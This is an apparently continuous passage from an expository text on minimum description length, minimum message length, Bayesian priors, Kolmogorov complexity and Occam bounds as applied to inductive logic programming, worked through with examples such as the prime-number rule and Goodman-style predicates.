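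They also set p(E) to 1, on the grounds that the evidence is correct. This is harmless as a way of dropping a constant, but taken literally it would make learning impossible. If the evidence had been certain beforehand, it would have probability 1 under every theory with a positive prior, so each theory's posterior would equal its prior.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and Solomonoff proposed different priors. Carnap took the probability of a theory to be the proportion of interpretations in which it is true, where an interpretation assigns true or false to every atomic statement. A theory that is true in finitely many out of infinitely many interpretations then has probability 0 and infinite information content, even if it can be written in a few symbols. Solomonoff's prior avoids this by using 2^−b, where b is the number of bits in the theory's shortest encoding. No algorithm can compute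 b for every theory, so ILP systems use approximations, the simplest of which is counting literals.

### The noise rate behind equal weights

To find the probabilities that would justify the size-plus-errors cost, with its equal weights for literals and errors, suppose that a literal takes λ bits, so that the whole cost is in units of λ bits. Suppose also that each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. If a hypothesis gets k of n examples wrong, the data cost is

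k log2(1/ε) + (n − k) log2(1/(1 − ε)) = n log2(1/(1 − ε)) + k log2((1 − ε)/ε)

The first term on the right is the same for every hypothesis, so each error effectively adds log2((1 − ε)/ε) bits. Equal weights require this to equal λ, which gives

ε = 1/(1 + 2^λ)

| Bits per literal | Implied label noise | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1/65 | 1.5 |
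| 10 | 1/1,025 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the cost function by a positive constant does not change which program minimizes it, so the cost function alone does not determine λ and is consistent with any row of the table. But if a literal takes five bits because the language has 32 literals, equal weights are correct only when about 3% of labels are wrong.

Hypotheses A and B tie at 14 units when an error counts the same as a literal, but the better one depends on the noise rate. At five bits per literal, B's rules take 40 more bits than A's, and B makes eight fewer errors on the 100 examples. If 10% of labels are wrong, each error adds log2 9, or 3.2 bits, to the description. B's fewer errors then save 25.4 bits, so A is better by 14.6 bits. If only 1% of labels are wrong, each error adds 6.6 bits, the saving rises to 53.0 bits, and B is better by 13.0 bits. To reflect these noise rates, an error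 would have to count as 0.63 literals in the first case and 1.33 in the second.

### Literal counts without a prior

The noise model gives the size-plus-errors cost a proper likelihood, but the hypothesis term of that cost is harder to justify. With one bit per literal, the matching prior would give a program of size s a weight of 2^−s. If the language contains more than 2^s programs of each size s, the weights of the programs of any one size add up to more than 1. Since there are infinitely many sizes, the total is infinite, and the weights cannot be normalized into a prior.

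With 32 literals to choose from at each place, there are 32^s strings of s literals. If each is a program, those of size 1 have a total weight of 16, those of size 2 a total of 256 and those of size 3 a total of 4,096, so the weights of all programs add up to infinity. The sum is still infinite after observing n labels, because every program gives them a probability of at least ε^n. One can still calculate how many times as probable one program is as another, but the weights cannot be normalized into posterior probabilities.

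A longer code for each literal solves the problem. Suppose the sender uses one bit to announce each literal, five bits to name it and one bit to end the program. A program of size s then takes 6s + 1 bits, and the programs' weights add up to exactly 1. The final bit is the same for every program, so λ is 6 and the implied noise is 1/65. At five bits per literal, the programs of each size would have a combined weight of 1, so the total over all sizes would be infinite. In this language, equal weights can therefore match a prior over programs of unlimited size only if the noise is below 1/33. If the system limits the size of programs, the total is finite and any λ gives a prior, though with a low λ most of the weight goes to the largest programs allowed.

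The ranking of programs is the same for every λ, but the absolute message length is not, and we need that length to judge whether the best program captures a real pattern. Suppose that coin tosses determine the labels of 15 examples. There are 32,768 programs of three literals and equally many ways to label 15 examples. If the programs classify the examples more or less at random, about one of them should match every label by chance. At one bit per literal, with the matching noise of 1/3, that program's message takes 3 + 8.8 = 11.8 bits. This is less than the 15 bits needed to list the labels directly, so the program seems to capture a pattern. With the valid code, its message takes 19.3 bits, which is more than the list needs, so we correctly conclude that the program explains nothing.

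### Stating a number to finite precision

Plain logic programs contain no real-valued parameters unless they use numerical thresholds, but a program's error rate is a real number. A sender has to round such a number to state it in the first part of a message. Coarser rounding shortens the first part but lengthens the second.

With n observations, a success rate can take n + 1 values, so stating it exactly takes log2(n + 1) bits. Grünwald explains that this is too precise. An estimate from n observations is typically wrong by about 1/√n, so values spaced about that far apart are enough, and naming one takes about ½ log2 n bits. For 1,000 observations, this is 5.0 bits instead of 10.0. If 41 of 100 trials succeed, encoding the outcomes with a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.41 takes only 0.03 more bits, while a rate of 0.5 takes 2.3 more. A hypothesis with k parameters needs about (k/2) log2 n bits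 for them, plus a small constant.

Strict MML, the exact form of Wallace's method, chooses the values that the sender may state so as to minimise the expected length of the whole message. Makalic and Schmidt work this out for the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Their formulas give these expected lengths:

| Values of the bias that the sender may state | Expected length in bits |
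|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 5.01 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 4.92 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.7 and 1 | 3.65 |

The four values in the last row are the best possible choice. Anyone who sees between one and four heads reports a bias of 0.25. For 100 trials, Dowe and colleagues list ten values, and any result from 33 to 49 successes leads to the estimate 0.41. This value is plausible throughout the range. It gives 41 successes a probability of 0.081, and 33 or 49 successes about 0.022 each, more than a quarter as much.

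Rounding also removes the difficulty with densities. Each value the sender can state now represents a range and has a positive probability, roughly the density multiplied by the width of the range. Expressing the parameter differently changes the density and the width in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. Finding the best set of values is generally intractable, so practical MML programs approximate the width from how quickly the likelihood changes with the parameter.

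### One hypothesis or an average

Even when the codes match a prior and a likelihood, the most probable hypothesis may not give the best predictions. Suppose that only three programs are possible, with these message lengths for the data so far:

| Program | Message length in bits | Posterior | Class of the next example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20.0 | 0.40 | positive |
| Q | 20.4 | 0.30 | negative |
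| R | 20.4 | 0.30 | negative |

MDL selects P, which classifies the next example as positive, but negative is the better guess because the programs that predict it have a combined probability of 0.60. If 1 in 33 labels is wrong, encoding the next label takes 3.0 bits on average with P alone and 1.0 bit with a weighted average of the three programs' predictions.

The difference matters most when several hypotheses have similar message lengths. Once one hypothesis is hundreds of times as probable as the rest put together, the average follows its predictions. A single hypothesis can also be easier to interpret. Grünwald gives the example of evolutionary trees, where a weighted mixture of several very different trees is almost impossible to interpret, so a biologist who wants insight into the data needs one tree. The same is true of rules that someone intends to read.

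Dowe and colleagues regard finding the most probable theory and making accurate predictions as separate and comparably important goals of science. They point to problems in which the amount of data per parameter stays limited however much data one collects. In these problems, maximising predictive accuracy can lead to estimates that never converge on the true values.

### Codes that state no hypothesis

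If the aim is only to compress the data, a two-part code is wasteful because it reserves three messages for the same data, one each using P, Q and R, when one would be enough. A mixture code avoids this by giving the data the probability Σ P(H) P(D|H), summed over all hypotheses. Grünwald shows that the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code, because a sum of positive terms is larger than any one of them. For the three programs, the mixture code takes 18.7 bits, compared with 20.0 for the two-part message that uses P, but it no longer identifies which program was used.

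A universal code compresses any data nearly as well as the best hypothesis in a given set. The mixture code is one example, and the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code is another. The NML code is based on the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives to each possible data set. These maxima add up to more than 1, but dividing each by their sum turns them into a probability distribution. The logarithm of that sum is the complexity of the set of hypotheses, and it is large if the set contains a good fit for many different data sets.

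For the number of heads in ten tosses, the maxima add up to 4.66, so the complexity is 2.22 bits. The next table compares the code lengths for three results. Its second column is a benchmark that uses the bias that best fits each result in hindsight, so no code can achieve it for all results.

| Heads in ten tosses | Best bias in hindsight | Mixture code | NML code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.46 | 2.22 |
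| 3 | 1.91 | 3.46 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 2.02 | 3.46 | 4.24 |

NML always takes 2.22 bits more than the benchmark. The mixture code takes fewer bits than NML for three or five heads, but it takes 3.46 bits more than the benchmark for zero heads. No code has a smaller worst-case excess over the benchmark than NML.

Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that modern MDL compares families of hypotheses by giving each family a single universal code. If the codes are mixtures, this is ordinary Bayesian model selection. But MDL also allows other codes, which are sometimes preferable, so they call it "quite different from Bayes". The NML code in the table, for example, uses no prior over values of the bias and gives no posterior over them.

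NML is of little use for the set of all logic programs. In the number task, a program can consist of any list of facts, so some program fits each of the eight ways to label 2, 3 and 5. The maximum likelihood is therefore the same for all eight, and NML gives every labelling 3 bits, the same as the plain list. The calculation needs some preference for short programs.

Grünwald and Roos multiply the likelihood by a luckiness function, v(H), before taking the maximum. The MDL estimate is the hypothesis with the largest P(D|H) v(H). If v is a prior, this is the hypothesis with the highest posterior. But v doesn't have to be a prior, as long as the maximum of P(D|H) v(H), summed over all possible data sets, is finite.

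This justifies the size-plus-errors cost in a way that Bayes' theorem cannot. Let v be 2^−λs for a program of size s, and let the noise be 1/(1 + 2^λ). There are only 2^n ways to label n examples, and each contributes at most 1 to the sum, so the sum is finite even if the programs' weights add up to infinity. The program with the lowest cost is then an MDL estimate for any positive λ. The length of a valid message is the cost plus the logarithm of the sum. This logarithm supplies the bits that were missing in the coin-toss example, and it doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every program.

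### Beliefs or tools

Followers of Wallace and of Rissanen agree on this arithmetic but disagree about what a code length means. In MML, it expresses a belief. Dowe and colleagues argue that information is subjective, since a message that tells people what they already know conveys none. A good code for theories gives short codewords to plausible theories, so choosing a code amounts to stating which theories are plausible. But Wallace distinguished the probabilities a code implies from a carefully considered prior, and he accepted codes that only roughly summarise vague beliefs, even if the implied probabilities do not add up to 1.

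Dowe and colleagues go further and claim that Bayes' rule exactly describes the degree of belief that results from a strict MML estimate. The coin example contradicts this. In the best code for ten tosses, the bias 0.25 covers four of the eleven equally likely results (one to four heads), so its coding probability is 4/11. With that bias, the probability of two heads is 0.28, and the prior probability of two heads is 1/11. Putting these numbers into Bayes' rule gives a "posterior" of 1.13, which cannot be a probability. The 4/11 is the probability that the result will be one of those four, which is different from a prior belief that the bias is 0.25. Strict MML is therefore similar to choosing the most probable hypothesis, but not identical to it.

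Rissanen rejected the idea that statistics should look for a true distribution. In a passage that Grünwald quotes, he warned against "the false assumption that the observed data actually were generated by a distribution". On this view, a hypothesis is a way to describe regularities in the data, and noise is whatever the hypothesis leaves uncompressed. Grünwald adds that one can use a code without believing that the matching distribution is true. Preferring simple hypotheses is a strategy for small samples and does not imply that the world is simple.

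Grünwald gives the example of fitting polynomials to data scattered around the curve y = e^x. No polynomial is the true curve, so a Bayesian who knows this should give every polynomial a probability of zero. MDL still works, selecting a low degree when there are few data points and higher degrees as more arrive, and the selected polynomials come ever closer to the curve. Bayesian methods often succeed in such cases too, but Grünwald finds it awkward to interpret their priors as beliefs, because the priors assign a total probability of 1 to hypotheses known to be false.

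The two schools also optimise different quantities. MML minimises the expected length of the message under the prior, while NML minimises the worst-case excess over the best hypothesis. Makalic and Schmidt see MML's ability to use prior information as an advantage, and they say MDL does not allow this. Luckiness functions have since removed much of this difference, as Makalic and Schmidt partly acknowledge, and Grünwald observes that the two approaches often give similar results in practice.

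Even when code lengths are treated as tools, the cost function must meet a requirement. Grünwald requires that if one of the hypotheses generated the data, MDL should find it given enough data. This is the reason for insisting on −log2 P(D|H) as the data cost. Suppose the code assigned to H matches the distribution of a rival, H′, while H′ has some other code. If H′ generates the data, the code assigned to H compresses them best, and MDL selects H however large the sample. The size-plus-errors cost avoids this mistake if the labels contain independent noise at the rate the cost implies, but otherwise it may not.

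The requirement restricts the code for hypotheses much less. For many sets of hypotheses, MDL will select the true one, given enough data, under any fixed code that gives it a finite length. With small samples, different codes lead to different hypotheses, and Grünwald concedes that the two-part form of MDL offers no principle for choosing among the codes.

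## How the choice of language sets the length of a hypothesis

The rule "f(X) if prime(X)" has only two literals because the background knowledge lists the primes. Suppose that the background instead provides greater(X,Y), meaning that X is greater than Y, and divides(Y,X), meaning that Y divides X without remainder. The same hypothesis then takes two rules:

composite(X) if divides(Y,X), greater(Y,1), greater(X,Y)

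f(X) if greater(X,1), not composite(X)

If the background has addition in place of division, the program must also define divides. It can do this with the fact divides(Y,Y) and the rule "divides(Y,X) if plus(Y,Z,X), divides(Y,Z)", where plus(Y,Z,X) means that Y + Z = X. All three programs have the same extension, but their sizes differ:

| Background predicates | Literals in the program | Positive examples needed to justify it |
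|---|---|---|
| prime | 2 | 3 |
| divides, greater | 7 | 8 |
| plus, greater | 11 | 12 |

The last column follows from the size-plus-errors cost, under which a program improves on the empty hypothesis only if it covers more positive examples than it has literals. Only four of the numbers 0 to 9 are prime, so without the predicate prime, no sample from that range could justify the general rule, and a list of the four primes would be shorter than the rule. The eighth prime is 19 and the twelfth is 37.

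Extra predicates increase the number of bits needed to name each literal, which a count of literals doesn't show. With 32 literals to choose from, naming one takes five bits, so the seven-literal program takes 35. If new predicates double the choice to 64, naming one takes six bits, and the two-literal rule takes 12. Every program that doesn't use the new predicates becomes longer by one bit per literal. A richer vocabulary therefore shortens some hypotheses and lengthens others, as the Kraft inequality requires.

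### Predicates that reverse a ranking

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". It applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".

The number task allows a similar trick if we extend it to the numbers 0 to 99. Let "preven" apply to the primes below 50 and to the even numbers from 50 up, and let "evime" apply to the even numbers below 50 and to the primes from 50 up. One language has the predicates prime and even, the other has preven and evime, and both have low (below 50) and high (50 or more). The lengths of two hypotheses are then:

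| Numbers with the property f | Literals using prime and even | Literals using preven and evime |
|---|---|---|
| all primes | 2 | 6 |
| primes below 50, even numbers from 50 up | 6 | 2 |

The mixed set's six-literal program in the first language is "f(X) if prime(X), low(X)" together with "f(X) if even(X), high(X)". If all the labelled examples are below 50, the primes and the mixed set make exactly the same errors as hypotheses, so only their lengths distinguish them. At five bits per literal, the lengths differ by 20 bits. The first language therefore makes the primes about a million times as probable as the mixed set, and the second language reverses that ratio.

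We have to mention the number 50 to define preven. Someone who grew up with preven and evime would have to mention it to define a prime, as a number that is preven below 50 and evime from 50 up, and could object to prime for that reason. Sterkenburg (2023) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language that makes it complex. Li and Vitányi (1992) ask in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* whether x^100 + 1 is more complicated than ax^17 + bx^2 + cx + d. They report that Karl Popper considered Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest adequate theory, meaningless on such grounds.

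### Kolmogorov complexity

One way to remove much of the dependence on language is to use a programming language that can express every computation. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Solomonoff's prior uses this length, which is uncomputable.

The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages there is a constant c such that

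|K1(x) − K2(x)| ≤ c for every x

where K1 and K2 are the complexities in the two languages. The proof uses an interpreter, a program in the first language that runs programs written in the second. Placing the interpreter in front of the shortest second-language program for x gives a first-language program for x. K1(x) therefore exceeds K2(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. An interpreter in the opposite direction gives the other half of the inequality, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

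The constant does not depend on x, but it can be large. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a change of language can shift the difference in length between two hypotheses by up to 2,000 bits. A plain list of 100 labels takes only 100 bits, so the choice of language can outweigh any evidence from 100 examples. Even a small constant can matter, since defining preven and evime in terms of prime and even takes only 12 literals, which is more than enough to reverse a preference of four literals.

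More data reduce the problem if the hypotheses fit them differently. With 40 extra bits of rules, hypothesis B overtook hypothesis A at about 125 examples. If a less convenient language added another 1,000 bits to B alone, B would not overtake A until about 3,180 examples. Li and Vitányi make the same point about priors with Richard von Mises's example of an urn of loaded dice. The posterior for one die's bias may depend heavily on the prior after a few throws, but after many throws it concentrates on the true bias whatever the prior was.

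Prediction with a universal prior has the same limitation. One of Solomonoff's models averages all computable predictors, giving predictor i a weight w(i). Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that on any sequence the average needs at most −log2 w(i) more bits than predictor i. With a weight of 2^−1,000, the excess can reach 1,000 bits. The proof works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1, so it doesn't justify giving simple predictors larger weights.

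The average is also not computable, and no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg proves this with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step.

### Ideal MDL

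Li and Vitányi use Kolmogorov complexity to define an ideal form of MDL, which they develop in *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length*, a section of their textbook. It selects the hypothesis that minimises

K(H) + K(D|H)

where K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when it receives H as input. This data cost exists even for a logic program, because it requires no probabilities.

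Taken literally, the rule is of little use. Up to a constant, the sum can never be smaller than K(D), and two trivial hypotheses, the empty hypothesis and the data themselves, always reach that minimum. The paper therefore restricts the choice to hypotheses for which the two complexities behave like the negative logarithms of a prior and a likelihood.

Ideal MDL requires the hypothesis to be typical of the prior, so that K(H) is close to −log2 P(H), and the data to be typical of the hypothesis, so that K(D|H) is close to −log2 P(D|H). Suppose the hypothesis is a fair coin and the data are 1,000 heads in a row. The likelihood is 2^−1,000, or 1,000 bits, but a program that prints 1,000 heads takes only about 17 bits plus a constant. Without the second condition, a fair coin would count as an excellent explanation of these data under ideal MDL.

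When both conditions hold and the probabilities are computable, the two criteria are related by

K(H) + K(D|H) − α ≤ −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D|H) ≤ K(H) + K(D|H)

Here α is the number of bits needed to describe the prior and the probabilities that H assigns to data. If the hypotheses selected by Bayes' theorem and ideal MDL both meet the conditions, the posterior of the MDL choice is at least 2^−α times the highest posterior. The two criteria nearly agree when α is small, but if α is 10 bits, the MDL choice could be about a thousand times less probable than the most probable hypothesis.

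Li and Vitányi can guarantee the first condition by choosing Solomonoff's prior, 2^−K(H), which makes every hypothesis typical. They call this prior an objective form of Occam's razor, but it is objective only up to the constant in the invariance theorem. That guarantee is too weak to rank "prime" against "preven".

### The Occam bound

Once someone has fixed a language, there might still be a reason to trust its short hypotheses. Anselm Blumer and colleagues gave one in 1987, in an argument that Sterkenburg calls influential. Its core is a short calculation that assumes the examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases to be predicted.

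Call a hypothesis bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of new cases. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis classifies m examples correctly is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With N hypotheses in all, the chance that at least one bad hypothesis fits every example is less than N e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A prefix code can describe at most 2^20 hypotheses in 20 bits or fewer. For an error rate of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.1 = 168.6. So with 169 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every hypothesis of 20 bits or fewer that fits them all has an error rate of at most 10%. Raising the limit by one bit requires about seven more examples.

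The derivation uses only the number of hypotheses. If we replaced the short hypotheses with 2^20 others, each a million bits long, 169 examples would still be enough, provided that we chose them all before seeing the data. Sterkenburg reports that Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, writing that the role of simplicity in such arguments was "only incidental". Daniel Herrmann later described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that selects from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

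The bound holds equally in the language of preven. If the primes are the right answer and the sample is drawn uniformly from the numbers 0 to 99, the preven rule is wrong about 35 of the 100 numbers, so it has almost no chance of fitting 169 examples. If the sample comes only from numbers below 50, both rules can fit it perfectly, but the guarantee then covers only numbers below 50. The bound avoids Goodman's problem without favouring natural predicates because it depends on future cases coming from the same distribution as past ones.

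### Trading errors for length

A similar bound applies to hypotheses that make some errors on the sample. For a single hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality states that the chance of an observed error rate at least t below the true one is at most e^(−2mt²). Allow a hypothesis of length L(H) a failure probability of δ × 2^−L(H). By the Kraft inequality, these allowances add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

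true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √((L(H) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For hypothesis A, with 20 bits and 10% errors, and hypothesis B, with 60 bits and 2% errors, the upper limits at δ = 0.05 are:

| Examples | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.0% | 49.2% |
| 1,000 | 19.2% | 16.9% |

Like the two-part message, the bound favours A for the small sample and B for the large one, but it switches at about 520 examples instead of 125. In another language, B might take 20 bits and A 60. B's limit for 100 examples would then be 31.0%, and the bound would favour B from the start. Both calculations are valid. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel to the earlier paper, quotes a conclusion from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook: "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

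Fixing the code in advance includes fixing the vocabulary. Otherwise, one could add a predicate that applies to exactly the positive examples, and a two-literal rule would fit any labels. An ILP user who keeps adding background predicates until a short program fits the examples is doing something close to this, and the bound no longer applies to the result.

### Objections to simplicity as evidence

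Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that a hypothesis's simplicity doesn't indicate how well it will predict. Part of his case, as Sterkenburg reports it, is that small sets of complex hypotheses have the same guarantees as small sets of simple ones. Another part is that the curves sin(αx) can fit very varied data with a single adjustable number, α. There are sets of points of any size for which every assignment of positive and negative labels matches the signs of some curve in the family. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, so for these curves it is infinite.

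The sine curves are evidence against measuring simplicity by the number of parameters, but much weaker evidence against measuring it in bits. Reproducing every possible labelling of m points requires 2^m different values of α, and no code can give all of them fewer than m bits, so the two-part message would save nothing on typical random labels. This reply does not answer Domingos's other argument, which applies to any measure of the simplicity of a single hypothesis.

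The same objection has come up in recent work on neural networks. Large networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so they do not select from a small set of hypotheses, yet they predict well when the labels are real. Many researchers explain this by saying that training favours the simplest networks that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual hypothesis with accurate prediction. Some bounds for compressed networks are informative, but they depend on an assumption about the data, namely that the networks that fit it are compressible under the chosen prior.

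In statistical learning theory, a set of hypotheses with a lower VC dimension has stronger learning guarantees. Sterkenburg thinks this justifies a preference for one kind of simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) questions this, calling the word "simplicity" vague and the broader relevance of simplicity to decisions unclear.

### Simplicity as a strategy

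Grünwald regards the preference for simplicity as a strategy. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, he writes that a strategy cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". Favouring some hypotheses is clever because the gain is large if a favoured hypothesis turns out to be good and the loss is small otherwise, which he calls luckiness.

The Occam bound shows how uneven the gain and loss can be. Suppose that there are 2^20 hypotheses. We could give each a codeword of 20 bits, or we could give 1,024 favourites 11 bits each and the rest 21. For the same error rate and failure probability as before, the examples needed are:

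| Code | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 20 bits for every hypothesis | 169 |
| 11 bits, for a favourite | 107 |
| 21 bits, for any other hypothesis | 176 |

A lucky choice of favourites reduces the number of examples needed by 62, while an unlucky one increases it by seven. Sterkenburg adds that bad luck is often recognisable. If the selected hypothesis has a short codeword but fits poorly, or fits well but has a very long codeword, the choice of favourites was probably wrong, which is a reason to reconsider the language.

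The philosopher John Norton objects that simplicity in such methods merely stands in for facts about the subject. He argues that a short description is a good guide to the truth only if someone has chosen the language so that true claims are short. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are stronger when the language suits the subject, but argues that the strategy is reasonable even for someone unsure whether it does. This answers Norton's charge that the preference for short descriptions must rest on a belief in a simple world. It does not explain why the 1,024 favourites should be short rules in familiar predicates, because any other 1,024 would give the same numbers.

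### The Bayesian defence

Dowe and colleagues argue that message length shows exactly how simple a theory is and when the data justify a more complex one, and that Bayesians can therefore account for the value of simplicity. Because their code lengths express beliefs, the preference for short hypotheses needs no separate justification. Anyone who finds "prime" more plausible than "preven" as the basis of a law should use a code in which "prime" is shorter, but its shorter length is not evidence for that judgement.

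They also describe strict MML as language-invariant, but this means only that it doesn't depend on how a parameter is expressed. The invariance doesn't cover a change from prime to preven, because that alters the prior over programs.

Bayes' theorem also favours some simple hypotheses without help from the prior. *It's all in your head* (2026) reviews this "automatic" razor. David MacKay explained in 1992 that it arises because complicated models spread their probability over many possible results. A fair coin gives five heads in ten tosses a probability of 0.246. A coin whose bias could equally well be anything gives each possible number of heads, from zero to ten, a probability of 0.091. Five heads therefore favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, while nine heads favour the unknown bias by 9.3 to 1. Because this razor penalises only flexible predictions, a hypothesis that makes precise predictions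 incurs no penalty, however long its description.

Long hypotheses must, in one sense, be less probable under any prior. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so if 32^s programs have s literals, their average prior is at most 32^−s. For four literals, that is less than one in a million. This limits the average for each length but not the probability of any particular program, so a consistent prior can still rank the six-literal definition of the mixed set above the two-literal rule for the primes.

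## Why a logical theory has no ready-made likelihood

A fixed language and code determine the hypothesis cost L(H). The data cost, −log2 P(D|H), also requires a likelihood, which logic only partly determines. Muggleton and De Raedt use the word "theory" for a hypothesis together with the background knowledge. Given the theory, a statement it entails has probability 1 and takes 0 bits, while a statement it contradicts has probability 0 and no finite code length. Logic and probability theory allow any other statement a probability from 0 to 1, so its code length could be anything from 0 bits to infinity.

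### Three consequences in the number task

Suppose that f is the property of being prime and that someone labelled f(3) false by mistake. The rule "f(X) if prime(X)" entails f(3), so this label has probability 0 given the rule. Even if the rule classified 999 of 1,000 examples correctly, its likelihood would be 0, because a product with one factor of 0 is 0. Its posterior would therefore also be 0. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) points out that no evidence, however strong, can raise a probability of 0.

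The general ILP algorithm that Muggleton and De Raedt describe relies on these zeros. If a hypothesis entails a negative example, the algorithm gives all generalisations of that hypothesis probability 0 and discards them. If a hypothesis fails to entail a positive example, the algorithm does the same with all specialisations of that hypothesis, even though these may be consistent with the example.

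Without the label on 3, the data are just f(2) and f(5). The one-literal rule "f(X)" has no conditions, so it applies to every number and entails both examples. The prime rule also entails them, as does a hypothesis that simply lists the facts f(2) and f(5). All three hypotheses have a likelihood of 1 and a data cost of 0 bits, so the likelihood gives no reason to prefer the prime rule to the other two.

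For example, the rule "f(X) if even(X)" entails f(2) but leaves f(5) and f(3) open, so the three original labels have no definite probability given this rule, and their code length could be 0 bits or a million.

The closed-world assumption makes all the open statements false. The even rule then gives f(5) a probability of 0, so missing a positive example rules out a hypothesis just as entailing a negative one does. There are 1,024 possible extensions over the numbers 0 to 9, and 128 of them contain 2 and 5 but not 3. A hypothesis with one of these 128 extensions has a data cost of 0 bits, and every other hypothesis has an infinite data cost. Minimising the two-part message then means choosing the shortest hypothesis without errors. The system Popper did this before Hocquette and colleagues adapted it to noisy data.

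### Counting interpretations

Rudolf Carnap's method of counting interpretations also gives open statements a probability. A model of a theory is an interpretation in which the theory is true. In the version Muggleton and De Raedt use, the probability of a statement given a theory is the proportion of the theory's models in which the statement is true.

To apply this to the prime rule, we drop the closed-world assumption for f but keep the background fixed, so that only 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime. The statements f(0) to f(9) can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. The rule forces f(2), f(3), f(5) and f(7) to be true and leaves the other six free, so it has 2^6 = 64 models. The statement f(4) is true in 32 of them and therefore has probability 1/2, as do the other five free statements. The same calculation gives a likelihood for every hypothesis:

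| Hypothesis | Models | Bits for f(2), f(5) and not f(3) | Bits for f(2) and f(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1,024 | 3 | 2 |
| the two facts f(2) and f(5) | 256 | 1 | 0 |
| f(X) if prime(X) | 64 | infinite | 0 |
| f(X) if even(X) | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| f(X) if odd(X) | 32 | infinite | 1 |
| f(X) | 1 | infinite | 0 |

Every open statement now has a number, but the other two difficulties remain. The label on 3 still refutes the prime rule, and the two positive examples still take zero bits to encode under "f(X)".

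The value 1/2 also depends on which statements we leave open. If the list of primes might be incomplete, prime(4) can also be true or false. Of the four combinations of prime(4) and f(4), the rule excludes only the one in which 4 is prime but lacks f. Since f(4) is true in two of the remaining three, its probability rises to 2/3. *Probabilistic Disjunctive Logic Programming* (2013) proposes counting only minimal models, those from which no true statement can be removed, and giving each the same probability if their number is finite. This suits programs with alternatives. If all we know is that f(4) or f(6) is true, there are two minimal models and each statement has probability 1/2. But the prime rule has only one minimal model, so every statement about f has probability 0 or 1, as under the closed-world assumption.

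### Overlapping hypotheses and independent examples

Used as a prior, Carnap's measure gives the prime rule a probability of 64/1,024, which corresponds to a code length of 4 bits. Each number in a rule's extension halves the number of models and so adds one bit. Muggleton and De Raedt state that the prior probabilities of logic programs must add up to 1 under both Carnap's approach and Solomonoff's. But they also give the empty program a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for the other programs. By the Kraft inequality, no prefix code for hypotheses can have the code lengths that these probabilities imply.

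The probabilities add up to too much because the hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. If f holds of every number, it also holds of every prime, so the models of "f(X)" are among the models of the prime rule. Multiplying a theory's probability by its likelihood gives the proportion of interpretations in which both the theory and the data are true, which can never be larger than the proportion in which the data are true. No hypothesis can therefore give a shorter message than the empty one, however many examples there are. For the examples f(2) and f(5), the total message length is 10 bits for "f(X)", 4 for the prime rule, and 2 each for the pair of facts and the empty hypothesis.

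Equal weights also rule out learning from experience. With no rule in place, the ten statements are independent, so nine positive examples leave the probability of the tenth at 1/2. Carnap therefore preferred a different measure. For ten numbers, it gives a probability of 1/11 to each possible count of numbers with the property, from 0 to 10, and divides that probability equally among the interpretations with that count. After two positive examples and no negative ones, the next number has the property with probability 3/4. This is Laplace's rule of succession again, applied here to how often f is true rather than to how often a hypothesis is wrong, as in the exceptions code.

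### Infinite domains

As the domain grows, the probability of a general rule shrinks. Over the numbers 0 to 999, the prime rule fixes 168 statements about f, so its information content under equal weights is 168 bits, though the rule is still only two literals long. Over all the natural numbers, "f(X)" has only one model, so its probability is 0. Muggleton and De Raedt call this a paradox because a probability of 0 makes the theory necessarily false.

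The prime rule leaves infinitely many statements free and so has infinitely many models. The proportion is then infinity divided by infinity, which Muggleton and De Raedt describe as undefined. We could instead take the limit over larger and larger finite domains, but then every theory that entails f for infinitely many numbers would have probability 0, while the pair of facts would keep its probability of 1/4, so the measure would exclude general rules and allow only lists of facts.

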